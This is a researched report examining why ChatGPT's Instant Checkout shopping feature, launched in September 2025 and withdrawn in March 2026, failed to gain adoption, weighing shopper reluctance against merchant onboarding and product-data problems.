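# Why ChatGPT's Instant Checkout failed to gain adoption, 2025–2026

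## How Instant Checkout worked and how OpenAI withdrew it

Instant Checkout let people in the United States buy products without leaving a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI launched it on September 29, 2025, with goods from American sellers on Etsy, an online marketplace. Walmart joined that autumn, and merchants using Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, were to follow. OpenAI withdrew the feature in March 2026. By then, few merchants had joined and, according to available accounts, few shoppers had used it to buy anything.

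Before Instant Checkout launched, ChatGPT already recommended products, with links to merchants' websites where shoppers could pay. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, compared this system to a Google search. A purchase made this way is called a click-out. Instant Checkout moved the payment into the chat, and OpenAI presented it as a first step toward agentic commerce, in which an AI system carries out part of the search or purchase for the buyer. The market-research firm Forrester's commentary *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* points out that "agentic" properly implies more autonomy than these systems had. In Instant Checkout, the user confirmed every step. Perplexity, a rival AI search company, had already launched a similar feature, "Buy with Pro", for its paying subscribers in November 2024 (Search Engine Land,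 *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT brings agentic commerce to life*).

### One order, step by step

When a user asked a shopping question, ChatGPT showed a list of products from across the web. One sample question in OpenAI's launch announcement, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), was "gifts for a ceramics lover". OpenAI said that it did not sell places on the list and ranked products purely on relevance. Products from merchants that took part in Instant Checkout had a "Buy" button.

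OpenAI also said that products with Instant Checkout were not ranked higher than others. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked those merchants partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, availability, quality and whether the merchant was the primary seller.

Prices and stock levels came from a product feed, a file or data stream in which the merchant lists what it sells. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Key concepts*, merchants can refresh the feed as often as every 15 minutes. Any change between refreshes would become apparent only when somebody tried to buy.

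Tapping "Buy" opened a checkout session, a running record of one purchase. The shopper saw it in ChatGPT, but the merchant's system stored it and worked out everything in it. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* shows the messages the two systems exchange, with sample figures. ChatGPT first sends the product's identifier and the quantity. The merchant's system returns the price, or an error if the product has sold out. The order can't proceed without a delivery address.

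Once the user supplies an address, the merchant's system sends back the delivery options and sales tax for that address, along with any notice the buyer has to see, such as the chemical warning California requires on some goods. In OpenAI's sample, the item costs $3.00, tax adds 30 cents and standard shipping adds $1.00, for a total of $4.30. The system selects the cheapest shipping by default. If the buyer prefers express delivery at $5.00, ChatGPT passes that choice along and the merchant's system recalculates the total as $8.30. The merchant's system does all the arithmetic, and ChatGPT displays the results to the user, who confirms or abandons the purchase.

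Shoppers paid with a card saved in ChatGPT, but the merchant had to charge it, so OpenAI used a payment token, a code that stands in for a card number. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor, the firm that charges cards on the shop's behalf. It also specifies the merchant, checkout session, currency, maximum charge and expiry time. The processor returns a single-use token, which OpenAI forwards to the merchant. For the sample order with standard shipping, the token would be valid for up to $4.30 at that one shop. A thief could not spend it elsewhere, and the merchant could not use it to charge for a second item. Stripe, the payments company that built the system with OpenAI, supplied the first working version, called Shared Payment Token.

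The merchant's own systems checked the order for signs of fraud, accepted or declined it, and charged the card through the shop's existing payment processor. ChatGPT then showed the user a confirmation or a refusal. The merchant shipped accepted orders like any others, and its system sent status updates to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* makes the seller the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale and answers for payment, refunds and, by default, tax. The seller's name appeared on the card statement, and the seller handled refunds and chargebacks, which are payments that a bank reverses after a cardholder complains. Under Stripe's launch release, merchants also had to calculate sales tax and remit it to the authorities. OpenAI, which would take a cut of the sale, likened ChatGPT to a personal shopper who carries information back and forth.

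These messages follow the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard by OpenAI and Stripe for exchanging product and order data between ChatGPT and a merchant's systems. OpenAI published it on launch day so that any merchant or developer could start building. A merchant had to set up a product feed, a system for handling checkout sessions, and a way of accepting the tokens. OpenAI advertised that a shop already using Stripe could enable the payments part with as little as one line of code, but this claim didn't cover the product feed or the checkout system.

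Merchants that built to the standard still needed OpenAI's approval to sell in ChatGPT, and they first had to pass a series of tests, such as showing that their systems could handle a declined card. Sellers on Etsy and Shopify did not need to apply individually. Each order could have only one delivery address and one shipping option. The message format allowed a list of several items, so the limit of one product per purchase seems to have come from the feature as OpenAI launched it, not from the protocol.

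### The launch promises and the fee

On September 29 OpenAI opened Instant Checkout to American users on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, for single-item purchases from Etsy sellers. It said "over a million" Shopify merchants were "coming soon", including the cosmetics brand Glossier and the clothing brands SKIMS, Spanx and Vuori. It planned to add multi-item carts, more merchants and more regions next, but gave no dates for any of these expansions.

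An Etsy spokesperson confirmed at the time of the first version that millions of items were available, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Jen Cornwell, the marketing executive who wrote Search Engine Land's account of the launch, complained that completing a purchase took a lot of prompting and that the selection was limited. Both could be true because an item eligible for purchase might never appear unless a conversation happened to lead to it.

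OpenAI planned to charge merchants what the announcement called a small fee on each completed purchase. Users would pay nothing extra, and prices would stay the same. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI would refund the fee if the buyer returned the product. Kahn saw the fee as a way to make money from ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid OpenAI nothing.

The size of the fee was not public until January 2026, when The Information, a technology business news site, reported that it was 4% for Shopify merchants. OpenAI had not officially confirmed the number as of January 23, according to InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026). Etsy and Walmart may have had different terms.

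On a $50 order, OpenAI's 4% fee would be $2, and the merchant would also pay the standard transaction charges. Max Sinclair, the founder of Azoma.ai, which helps brands appear in AI answers, called this a bargain compared with Amazon's 8–15%, or $4 to $7.50 on the same order. He also said, without giving a source, that OpenAI was spending $400 million a month more than it earned. If that was right, OpenAI would have needed 200 million such orders a month to close the gap. The fee could matter to OpenAI's finances only if very large numbers of people regularly bought things in ChatGPT.

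Ann Gehan, a reporter at The Information, explained that Shopify merchants could switch each AI platform on or off, and that products from merchants who switched ChatGPT off would still appear in its answers with a link to the merchant's own website. Merchants who declined Instant Checkout therefore avoided the 4% fee and still had their products shown in ChatGPT, but they gave up possible sales to shoppers who would have bought in the chat and would never have followed the link.

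### From launch to withdrawal

Walmart was the first big retailer to announce that it would join. On October 14, 2025, it said that its customers and members of Sam's Club, its warehouse chain, would "soon" be able to buy through Instant Checkout (Walmart, 2025). Sales began in November, which roughly matches a report in the trade publication Grocery Dive that Walmart joined about a month after the launch.

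According to Gehan, most Shopify merchants would be able to sell directly through ChatGPT from January 26, 2026, and through Microsoft's and Google's chatbots as well. But on March 3, Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools.

On February 25, Gehan was still writing that AI companies had mostly given up on agents that browse retailers' sites and had turned to putting checkouts inside chatbots. One week later, Gehan and Sri Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI was scaling back its own chatbot checkout. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that purchases would now take place inside apps that plug into ChatGPT instead of from the product listings in its search results.

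The Information published this report on March 4, 2026, at 5:20 p.m. Pacific time, according to its own listing. Accounts of the report give different dates because it was already March 5 in London, and news agencies and the stock market didn't react until that day. Expedia's shares rose more than 12% on March 5, Booking's 8% and Tripadvisor's 5%, as Jain (2026) reported for Reuters in *Online travel stocks rise after report that OpenAI to scale back direct checkouts*. OpenAI had never sold travel through Instant Checkout, but investors had feared that it might, and that chatbots would then cut out the booking sites.

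The date the "Buy" button itself disappeared is less certain. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* says OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on March 4 for Shopify merchants and other retailers. That is also the date of The Information's article, and Forrester offers no separate evidence for it. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of speeding up its use of AI, told a Morgan Stanley conference the same day that the feature would be gone by "this time next month", according to Claw Times, an obscure website and a weak source. If the quotation is accurate, Instant Checkout was still running for Walmart at that point. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies* says CNBC reported on March 20 that OpenAI had confirmed the end of the feature. Most likely, the decision became public on March 4 and OpenAI wound the feature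 down over the following weeks, perhaps at different times for different retailers.

OpenAI gave its own account on March 24 in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), which is mostly about new tools for browsing and comparing products and does not plainly state that Instant Checkout had closed. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) used the word "deprioritizing". OpenAI wrote that the first version had lacked flexibility and that merchants would now use their own checkouts. Shoppers who found a Shopify merchant's product in ChatGPT would pay in that merchant's online store, which opened in a browser window inside the chatbot. Merchants could also build their own apps to run inside ChatGPT, and Walmart released one that day. OpenAI kept ACP, with a new emphasis on carrying product information.

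In early March the spokesperson had described the change more gently. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* quotes the statement that "instant checkout is moving to apps", where purchases could happen "more seamlessly". But apps were already a separate product. Evans (2026), a technology analyst's newsletter, explains that Instant Checkout users bought from ChatGPT's own feed, while an app embeds part of the merchant's own service in the chat. Little of Instant Checkout moved to apps. OpenAI stopped running a checkout and left merchants to run their own.

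None of this explained why OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout. Gehan and Muppidi, who could ask both the spokesperson and a person inside the project, wrote that the reasons for the change were "unclear", and OpenAI later said only one sentence about flexibility. Four explanations from other people have circulated since.

One explanation is that shoppers did not want to pay inside a chat. An unnamed person familiar with the project told The Information that OpenAI's staff had seen users research products in ChatGPT without buying them there. A second is that OpenAI could connect too few merchants, because keeping prices and stock accurate across many separate shops was too hard to do quickly. A third is that, as of February 2026, OpenAI still had no system to collect sales tax and pass it on to the states, according to The Keyword's retelling of The Information's reporting. The fourth, which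 OpenAI itself gave, is that the checkout was too inflexible for merchants, who wanted features such as coupons, loyalty schemes and full shopping carts.

These explanations are compatible, and some may reinforce each other. Landymore suggested in *OpenAI's Pivot Into Shopping Has Been a Disaster* that OpenAI had little incentive to do the hard work of running a storefront because so few users completed purchases. The effect could just as easily run the other way, since people have few chances to use a checkout that covers few shops.

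## The case that shoppers did not want to pay inside a chat

The claim that people liked to shop in ChatGPT but not to pay there comes mainly from an unnamed person who told The Information that OpenAI staff had seen users research products in ChatGPT without buying them there. Their account is one sentence in the report, and OpenAI has published no study or data to support it.

The person may well have been right. ChatGPT opened a checkout session whenever somebody tapped "Buy", so OpenAI could count how many people started a purchase and how many finished. But the sentence describes what users did without explaining why. Somebody who researched kettles in ChatGPT and never bought one there might have distrusted the checkout, been weeks away from buying, or seen only kettles without a "Buy" button.

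Retellings have made the claim sound more certain. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed* presents it as something "OpenAI found" and doesn't mention the anonymous source, and other versions call it user research. Modern Retail kept the attribution and added that several people involved with Instant Checkout had told it and other outlets that the program did not drive sales. This is better evidence that sales were low, but not better evidence of why. In its March 24 post, OpenAI wrote that people were starting their shopping in ChatGPT "to explore, compare, and figure out what to buy", which fits the first half of the anonymous account but doesn't settle the second.

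The case rests on more than this one person. Surveys taken while Instant Checkout was live show that many people researched products with AI but few relied on it for the whole purchase. Data from online shops show that people who leave a chatbot for a retailer's website buy there increasingly often. There are also ordinary reasons why someone might choose a product in one place and pay in another.

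### What shoppers said they did

Only a minority of American adults who use the internet were searching for products with ChatGPT while Instant Checkout was running. When Forrester surveyed them in December 2025, 35% of Gen Z, 32% of millennials and 23% of Gen X said they had done so in the past month, and the share was in single digits for older generations. In February 2026, 71% of online adults told Forrester they had searched for products on Google in the past month, and 54% had used Amazon.

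In March 2026, Forrester asked a panel of regular users of AI answer tools what they used them for. General questions and product research ranked highest, and completing a purchase ranked last. This is the most direct survey support for the view, but Forrester gave the ranking without percentages. The panel also included people in the United Kingdom and Canada, where Instant Checkout was not available.

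In December 2025, Semrush, which sells software for tracking how brands appear in search results and AI answers, surveyed 1,030 American shoppers who had tried AI tools. It published the results on March 5, 2026, one day after the news of the withdrawal. *How AI Tools Influence the Modern Buyer Journey* (Loktionova, 2026) reports that half of the respondents had bought something after researching it with AI. When asked how they shop, 40% said they research or compare with AI and complete the purchase elsewhere, and 39% said they ask AI for recommendations and then go to a marketplace such as Amazon. Only 20% said they use AI from the first research to the final decision.

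In the same survey, however, 22% of respondents said they had completed a purchase directly inside an AI tool. Chain Store Age's *Artificial intelligence becomes mainstream shopping tool* reports that 38% of American respondents to a survey by Omnisend, a marketing-software firm, said they had bought something directly inside ChatGPT. If more than a third of American consumers had done that, Etsy would be unlikely to have reported low sales, so many respondents probably counted purchases they made after following a link.

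Exploding Topics, a trend-research firm that Semrush owns, surveyed 1,009 US consumers and asked those who shop with AI which description best fitted how they do it. Search Engine Land's *New data* reports that 2.18% of these AI shoppers, about 17 people, said they do everything in AI, from research to checkout. Semrush's 38% came from asking whether people had ever bought inside an AI tool, whereas Exploding Topics asked about their usual practice. Some gap is therefore natural, but this one is too large for both figures to be a good guide to how common in-chat purchases were.

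Browsing records give another reason to be wary of self-reports. In the Semrush survey, 94% said they click links in AI answers at least sometimes. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used households' browsing records and found that 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT made no recorded visit from it to an outside website in ten months. The samples differ (Semrush's respondents also used the AI answers built into Google's search), but the two figures are still hard to reconcile.

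Surveys about willingness to let AI buy things are weak evidence that shoppers did not want to pay inside a chat, because most of them cover AI choosing products or paying on its own, which Instant Checkout never did. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers in January 2026 and found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision in any one product category, while 31% would let it narrow the choices for household supplies. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reported that in April, three-quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an AI agent paying on its own, even within spending limits they had set. Instant Checkout users picked the product and confirmed the payment themselves, so someone who rejected everything Gartner and Forrester described could still have been willing to use it.

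Polls that asked about checkout itself got more favorable answers. PYMNTS's *AI-Driven Convenience Is Replacing Traditional Shopping for Consumers* reports that 52% of AI users would rather complete a purchase inside the AI tool and 48% on the merchant's site. In August 2026, ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* reported that three in four of the more than 2,000 Americans surveyed would use an AI instant checkout for at least one type of product. That survey, conducted for the advertising agency Croud, also found that 69% would let AI buy something without asking them first, close to the reverse of Forrester's result four months earlier. Because the answers vary this much with the pollster and the wording, they deserve little weight on either side.

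### What visitors from ChatGPT did at online shops

Sales records are better evidence than opinions. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) uses web-analytics data from 973 online shops with about $20 billion in combined yearly revenue. From February to early August 2025, the period of its main analysis, the shops received 4.1 million visits from ChatGPT. About 44,000 of these ended in a purchase, or roughly 11 per 1,000, compared with about 15 per 1,000 for all visits.

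These raw rates can mislead because ChatGPT may send people to different kinds of shop than Google does. Kaiser and Schulze therefore adjusted for shop, device type and month. After these adjustments, visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, and visitors from affiliate links, which earn a commission for the site that carries them, were 86% more likely. Only visitors from paid social media advertising were less likely to buy than those from ChatGPT. The gap with unpaid search is small, and it was not statistically significant in six of the paper's twelve robustness checks.

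All of these people paid on the merchant's own website, so an unfamiliar checkout inside the chat can't explain why ChatGPT's visitors bought less. They seem to have been less ready to buy. Shopping is also a small part of ChatGPT use. Kaiser and Schulze cite an estimate by Chatterji and colleagues (2025) that 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve purchasable products.

The study has two important limits. It credits each sale to the last link the shopper followed, so if someone chose a coffee machine in ChatGPT and then found the shop through Google, the sale is credited to Google. Its data also end on August 2, 2025, eight weeks before Instant Checkout opened. The conversion rate of visitors from ChatGPT was already rising during the year, although their average order was shrinking.

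Later figures from Adobe, whose software tracks visits to US retail sites, suggest that the rise continued. In March 2025, visits from AI tools were 38% less likely than other visits to end in a purchase. A year later, in the month OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, they were 42% more likely to, according to PYMNTS's *AI Traffic Outperforms Paid Search for US Retailers, Adobe Says*. The lead had grown to 90% by September 2026, according to Sugue's *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (2026). Shopify found that AI-referred shoppers converted nearly 50% better than those from unpaid search among its own merchants, PYMNTS's *Retail’s Best Customer Now Arrives From ChatGPT* (2026) reports. The number of visits also rose 91% in a year, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe's figures combine all AI tools, and Adobe and Shopify both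 sell services to retailers that want this traffic.

By March 2026, people who clicked through from ChatGPT to a shop bought more readily than other visitors. The explanation that ChatGPT users were only looking, which was plausible in mid-2025, no longer fit this group well. If they still did not buy in the chat, it is more plausible that they preferred to pay at the shop.

People who follow a link from ChatGPT to a shop are a small and unusual group. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* reports that, in household browsing records, the monthly share of ChatGPT sessions leading to any outside website peaked near 6.7%, and that covers every topic, not just shopping. People who click have probably settled on a product already. Most of them also had no "Buy" button in the chat, so their purchases at the shop show that they were willing to pay there but give little evidence of whether they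 would have refused to pay in the chat.

### Why a shopper might leave the chat to pay

Habit is the simplest explanation. Leigh McKenzie, an executive at Semrush, told Search Engine Land that consumers still default to checkouts they trust, such as Apple Pay, Google Wallet and Amazon's one-click ordering. These services already store the shopper's card and often the address. OpenAI designed Instant Checkout to spare shoppers from filling in forms, but returning customers of large retailers already had little to fill in. Their retailer accounts also kept a record of past orders, which made it easier to find a receipt or buy the same size again. Paying in ChatGPT could mean entering a card in a new place and losing that order history. None of the surveys measured how much this mattered.

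Some people also did not want to give an AI company their card details. The payment token kept the card number from the merchant, but shoppers still had to trust OpenAI with the number. In the Exploding Topics survey, 51% of consumers were at least somewhat uncomfortable with AI tools storing their card details, and more than a third of those under 30 were very uncomfortable. But about half of the most frequent AI shoppers, the people most likely to try Instant Checkout, told the pollsters they were "very comfortable" with it, Search Engine Land reports.

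Shoppers may also have left the chat because they didn't fully trust its answers and wanted to check them, not because they objected to paying there. In the Semrush survey, 86% said they verify AI's brand recommendations at least sometimes. Google was the most common place to check, at 68%, and 48% used the brand's own website. Gartner found in late 2025 that 54% of people who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase had to double-check everything it told them. A shopper who has opened the brand's website to confirm a price can buy the product there, and would have to return to ChatGPT to use Instant Checkout.

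Shoppers may also have worried about who would help if an order went wrong. Clayton Nelson, who is in charge of AI and large partnerships at the travel company Expedia, told Modern Retail that visitors from AI search convert at high rates but want to book with a brand they trust, not inside an AI platform. He put this down partly to service, "so they know they are supported if something goes wrong". This argument is stronger for travel, where a canceled flight or a lost hotel booking can ruin a holiday, than for a $20 mug. Nelson offered no data, and Expedia makes its money from people who book with it.

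The seller remained the merchant of record and handled refunds, so Instant Checkout left shoppers with the same help as before, but they may not have known that. Forrester found that consumers expect the AI platform to answer for an AI agent's mistake with a purchase, and that they aren't confident anyone will protect them. Merchants disagree about who is responsible. PayPal's *What merchants really think about agentic commerce* reports that 46% of large companies and 41% of small ones blame the platform that carried out a disputed AI purchase. These findings concern agents that buy on a person's behalf, but a first-time user of Instant Checkout could easily have been just as unsure whom to call about a problem.

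### Few people had the chance

The main objection to this explanation is that few merchants had joined, so shoppers were rarely offered the chance to pay in a chat. Awareness was also low. In the Exploding Topics survey, 43% of respondents were not at all aware of tools for checking out inside an AI chat, and another 23% were only vaguely aware. One would expect low use under these conditions even if shoppers did not mind paying in a chat.

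People can also know about a payment method for years before they use it. Apple Pay is quick, secure and built into a phone that people already own, but Forrester points out that it took more than a decade before one in four American online adults had bought something with it in the previous three months. Instant Checkout had about five months before OpenAI announced the change. Forrester had been skeptical of the idea from the start, but still judged that OpenAI had ended it early. An Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that ChatGPT was still a new channel and that the lack of demand for buying inside it was not necessarily surprising.

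Habits were also changing quickly in those months. If Adobe's figures are right, visitors from AI tools went from much worse customers than average to much better ones within a year. Kaiser and Schulze suspect, but do not claim to have proved, that people were learning to use chatbots for shopping. In their data, ChatGPT's visitors compared better with other visitors at shops whose customers were younger or keener on technology. Evidence from the winter of 2025–26 may therefore show only what shoppers wanted before they got used to shopping with chatbots.

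The objection is limited, because Etsy alone had millions of items on sale in ChatGPT from the start, so some users must have seen the "Buy" button and ignored it. Separating reluctance from lack of opportunity would require knowing how many people saw the button and what share of them paid, but OpenAI has never published those numbers. The closest public substitute is a comparison from Walmart. Purchases inside ChatGPT had a conversion rate three times lower than those that sent the shopper to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

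## The case that too few merchants could be connected

OpenAI had promised that more than a million Shopify merchants would join Instant Checkout, but almost none went live. If that is why the feature failed, shoppers' feelings about paying in a chat may have mattered little.

### How many Shopify merchants went live

Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told a conference on March 3, 2026, the day before the news of the withdrawal, that "about a dozen" merchants were using the company's technology for selling through AI, according to *Shopify opened the AI shopping floodgates. So far, not much has happened* (Sagan, 2026). This is the best-known figure, but about a month earlier Shopify had given Forrester's analysts a higher one, "closer to 30 and climbing".

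Finkelstein's dozen merchants in March covered ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot together, according to Retail Systems. The 30 in February seems to cover Instant Checkout alone, since Forrester analyst Emily Pfeiffer described it that way to CNBC, according to Claw Times. The figures are hard to reconcile, because at any one time ChatGPT can't have had more merchants than all three chatbots together. Some merchants may have dropped out between February and March, or Finkelstein may have been speaking loosely.

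It makes little difference which number is right. Twelve merchants are 0.0012% of the million that OpenAI promised, and 30 are 0.003%.

The few merchants that were connected were well-known brands, so a count of shops understates how much was on sale. A Shopify spokesperson told Sagan that Glossier and SKIMS were among the first to test the technology, in November 2025. By February 11, Spanx, Vuori, the cup maker Stanley and the shoe brand Steve Madden were also live on at least one AI platform, according to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarizes an interview with Finkelstein.

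But big brands alone could not have filled the gap. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, counts 118 Shopify users among North America's 2,000 largest online retailers, with combined web sales of about $10.5 billion in 2025. All Shopify merchants sold $378 billion that year. The totals are not strictly comparable, because Shopify's includes other countries, but the 118 retailers' sales are equal to less than 3% of it. Most of what people buy from Shopify merchants comes from shops too small to make such a list, and OpenAI could not have added those one at a time.

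### Who was holding up the rollout

In September 2025, Shopify advertised selling in ChatGPT with "no links or redirects, just seamless commerce". The first brands went live about two months later. A wider opening was expected on January 26 but did not happen, and in early February the number of live brands was still around 30.

Finkelstein attributed this to the AI companies, not the merchants. TechRound quotes him as saying that "the only reason it's gated" was that Shopify was "just waiting for the agent applications", meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT, "to continue to open the doors". He expected thousands more merchants to be live within a couple of weeks, and millions in perhaps a year. If he was right, the figure of a dozen reflects how many merchants the AI companies had let in and is little evidence of how many wanted to join.

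Other reporting supports him. OpenAI had to connect each active retailer individually, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*, which summarizes a report by The Information. OpenAI's launch material had told Shopify sellers that they would not need to apply, but at least one, with about $300 million in annual sales, applied to join the test version of the checkout. When its chief executive asked the company's Shopify representative for news, the representative said that the rollout was going slowly, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s retail push highlights AI’s data integration hurdle*, which also draws on The Information. OpenAI should have been eager to include a merchant of that size.

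Connecting a merchant directly involved a lot of checking. According to an unofficial copy of the rules, Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Product Feed Spec*, the merchant signed up, agreed with OpenAI on where to send its product feed, and supplied a first sample so OpenAI's indexing team could confirm the file was readable. OpenAI's own checklist also called for working links to the shop's terms and privacy policy, and for the shop's systems to accept traffic from OpenAI's internet addresses. None of these steps is hard, but repeating them for every retailer takes time.

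Merchants also had to wait for approval to sell through Microsoft's Copilot. In Stripe's product demonstration *Agentic commerce under the hood*, a presenter playing the owner of an outdoor-equipment shop submits his request with one click, then has to wait for Copilot's team.

If Shopify had about 30 merchants live three months after the first brands joined, it was adding roughly ten a month. At that pace, reaching a million would have taken more than 8,000 years. OpenAI and Shopify can't have meant to continue that way, so the plan must have depended on opening the feature to all merchants at once when the system was ready. OpenAI gave up before that happened. Under such a plan, we would expect a low count in March whether or not merchants were keen to join.

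Finkelstein was nonetheless speaking to investors and had an interest in blaming someone else for the delay. "The only reason" is also too strong. Evans points out that joining was optional for Shopify stores, so some merchants may have turned it down. Some may have disliked the 4% fee, and others could not have joined because native checkout in ChatGPT required Shopify's own payment service, according to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*. The $300 million applicant shows only that not every merchant refused. Knowing how many merchants OpenAI invited and how many of those refused would settle the matter, but neither company has published those numbers.

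Later events do not settle the question either. In March, Shopify emailed merchants that the ChatGPT channel would launch "by default" for their stores. On March 24 it said that millions of merchants could now sell inside AI chats, Axios reported. That was far more than Finkelstein had forecast three weeks earlier, but shoppers now paid in the merchant's own online store. Shopify had also switched the channel on for these merchants, many of whom may never have considered selling through ChatGPT.

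### How prices and stock go out of date

In his remarks, Finkelstein didn't mention a problem that Shopify itself was working on. While Instant Checkout was still running, Gehan reported in The Information that trouble with "wrangling product data" had kept the checkout from most of the promised shops. Two people familiar with the work told her that OpenAI, Shopify and Stripe were looking for better ways to standardize and share merchants' product information. The sources are anonymous, but there are two of them, and their account doesn't flatter any of the three companies.

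Shopify had been more optimistic before the launch. In August 2025, Finkelstein told investors that Shopify Catalog, the company's database of merchants' products for AI agents, made search results "clear, accurate and up to date", with live prices and stock (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

ChatGPT gets product information by crawling or through a feed. In crawling, a program visits a shop's web pages and copies them. If the shop then changes its prices, the copy is out of date until the program's next visit. The pages may also lack information a buyer needs. Many shops show whether a size is available only after the visitor selects it, and calculate delivery dates and shipping costs only after the visitor enters an address.

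Pfeiffer told CNBC that data scraped from websites was often wrong about stock, delivery times and shipping costs. "Crawling and scraping is inadequate to get the full breadth of product data," she said, according to Claw Times. She had already complained in her Forrester post on costs that merchants have little control over the descriptions, pictures and prices that a chatbot assembles from their websites.

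A feed is better because the merchant decides what goes into it. In OpenAI's current guide, a sample entry for a blue ceramic mug lists an identifier, a price of $18.00 and the availability "in_stock". A shoe needs a separate entry for each combination of size and color, since each has its own stock. OpenAI rejects an entry that leaves availability blank but accepts "unknown", so a feed can include a product without confirming that the shop has it. Checkout is off unless the merchant turns it on.

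Feeds also go out of date, at a rate that depends on the merchant. Alhena's *ChatGPT Shopping Product Feed*, a software vendor's guide, says the 15-minute refresh has been superseded and merchants now upload their full catalog at least once a day. A shop that uploads only once a day could be showing yesterday's stock.

The information can also be wrong before the merchant sends it. EMARKETER explains that a merchant's catalog is usually spread over several systems, such as those for pricing and fulfillment, that were not designed to answer an AI agent's questions. Even availability has to be converted into set labels. commercetools, which makes software for online shops, tells its customers to list an item as "in_stock" if they have it, "out_of_stock" if they don't, and "preorder" if they don't but expect more. A merchant that does not take preorders has to change the last rule, or ChatGPT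 may offer something the merchant will not sell.

One shop can fix such things in an afternoon, but fixing them for a million shops, each with its own labels, is much harder. McKenzie of Semrush told Search Engine Land that bringing tens of millions of product entries into a common format in real time is a "decade-scale problem". He said Google had already solved it with Merchant Center, the service shops use to send Google their product data. The research firm IDC similarly argued in *Is there a play for OpenAI in agentic commerce?* (2026) that OpenAI might write the software for a commerce platform in months but would need years to gather the listings and merchant relationships.

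### A shoe that has sold out

Suppose a shop has one pair of a running shoe left in size 10. At noon it sends out its product feed, which lists size 10 as in stock. At 12:05 somebody buys the pair on the shop's website. ChatGPT keeps offering that size until the next update, due at 12:15.

At 12:10 a shopper who has been comparing running shoes in ChatGPT taps "Buy" on size 10. The shop's system checks its own records and returns an error because that size is out of stock. The shopper isn't charged but has wasted time choosing the shoe. With a daily feed, the wrong stock entry could last until noon the next day. With crawling it could last longer, and the crawler might have recorded the shoe as in stock because sizes 7 and 13 still were.

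A price can be out of date in the same way. If the shop ended a sale at 12:05 and raised the shoe's price to $110, its system would return the new price, and the shopper would see a total $20 higher than expected just before paying. The shopper would discover an incorrect delivery date at about the same point, after entering an address.

The costly mistake is an error in the shop's own stock records. If the last pair left the warehouse yesterday and nobody recorded it, the system accepts the order and charges $90, and ChatGPT confirms the purchase. Hours later, a warehouse worker finds the shelf empty. The shop has to cancel the order, refund the $90 and deal with an annoyed customer, who may already have complained to the bank. This can happen with orders on any website, though, not just through ChatGPT.

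Fashion retailers often run out of the sizes that most people want. Style Arcade, which supplies them with stock-planning data, told TechRound that the average fashion retailer misses 22% of demand in its faster-selling sizes and holds 18% too much stock in the slower ones.

Most of these errors would have surfaced before anyone paid, so bad data mainly lost OpenAI sales and some of its users' trust. It did less harm when people followed a link to buy from the shop's own site. A shopper who found size 10 sold out there could look at other colors and similar shoes, while the same shopper in the chat got an error message. The data was good enough for a recommendation with a link, but perhaps not for a sale in the chat. This may be why Shopify could put millions of merchants' products into ChatGPT within three weeks of the withdrawal, after connecting a few dozen merchants at most for checkout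 in five months.

Finkelstein later told investors, on a call about Shopify's first-quarter results, that visitors from AI searches that used Shopify's catalog were twice as likely to buy as those from general AI searches, which often rely on scraped or outdated information (Marketing Brew, *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI*, 2026). Shopify wants merchants and AI companies to use its catalog, and the two groups of visitors may have differed in other ways, but it is plausible that better data leads to more purchases.

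OpenAI has since moved the same way. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that ChatGPT was taking more of its product picks from feeds. But that same month, *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) described tests in which the firm QAwerk found that shops' product data, checkouts and refunds were still not ready for AI agents.

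Forrester also called inventory management "disastrously absent" from the plan, a problem that better feeds would not fix. A retailer that opens a new sales channel normally decides which products to sell there and sets stock aside for it. Chatbots usually had access only to whatever was for sale on the merchant's website. They showed items that had run out and offered exclusive products that the merchant had never meant to sell through a chatbot. An executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail in October 2025 that Instant Checkout needed real-time inventory tracking, among other things, before it would be ready. According to Modern Retail, it never reached that point.

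### Etsy's shelves were full

Etsy is the obvious test of this explanation, because OpenAI needed only one connection to bring in its millions of items. Etsy also keeps its listings in one system, which should have spared OpenAI much of the trouble it had with separate shops. Yet Etsy's sales through Instant Checkout were low, and a shortage of merchants can't explain why people didn't buy the items that were available.

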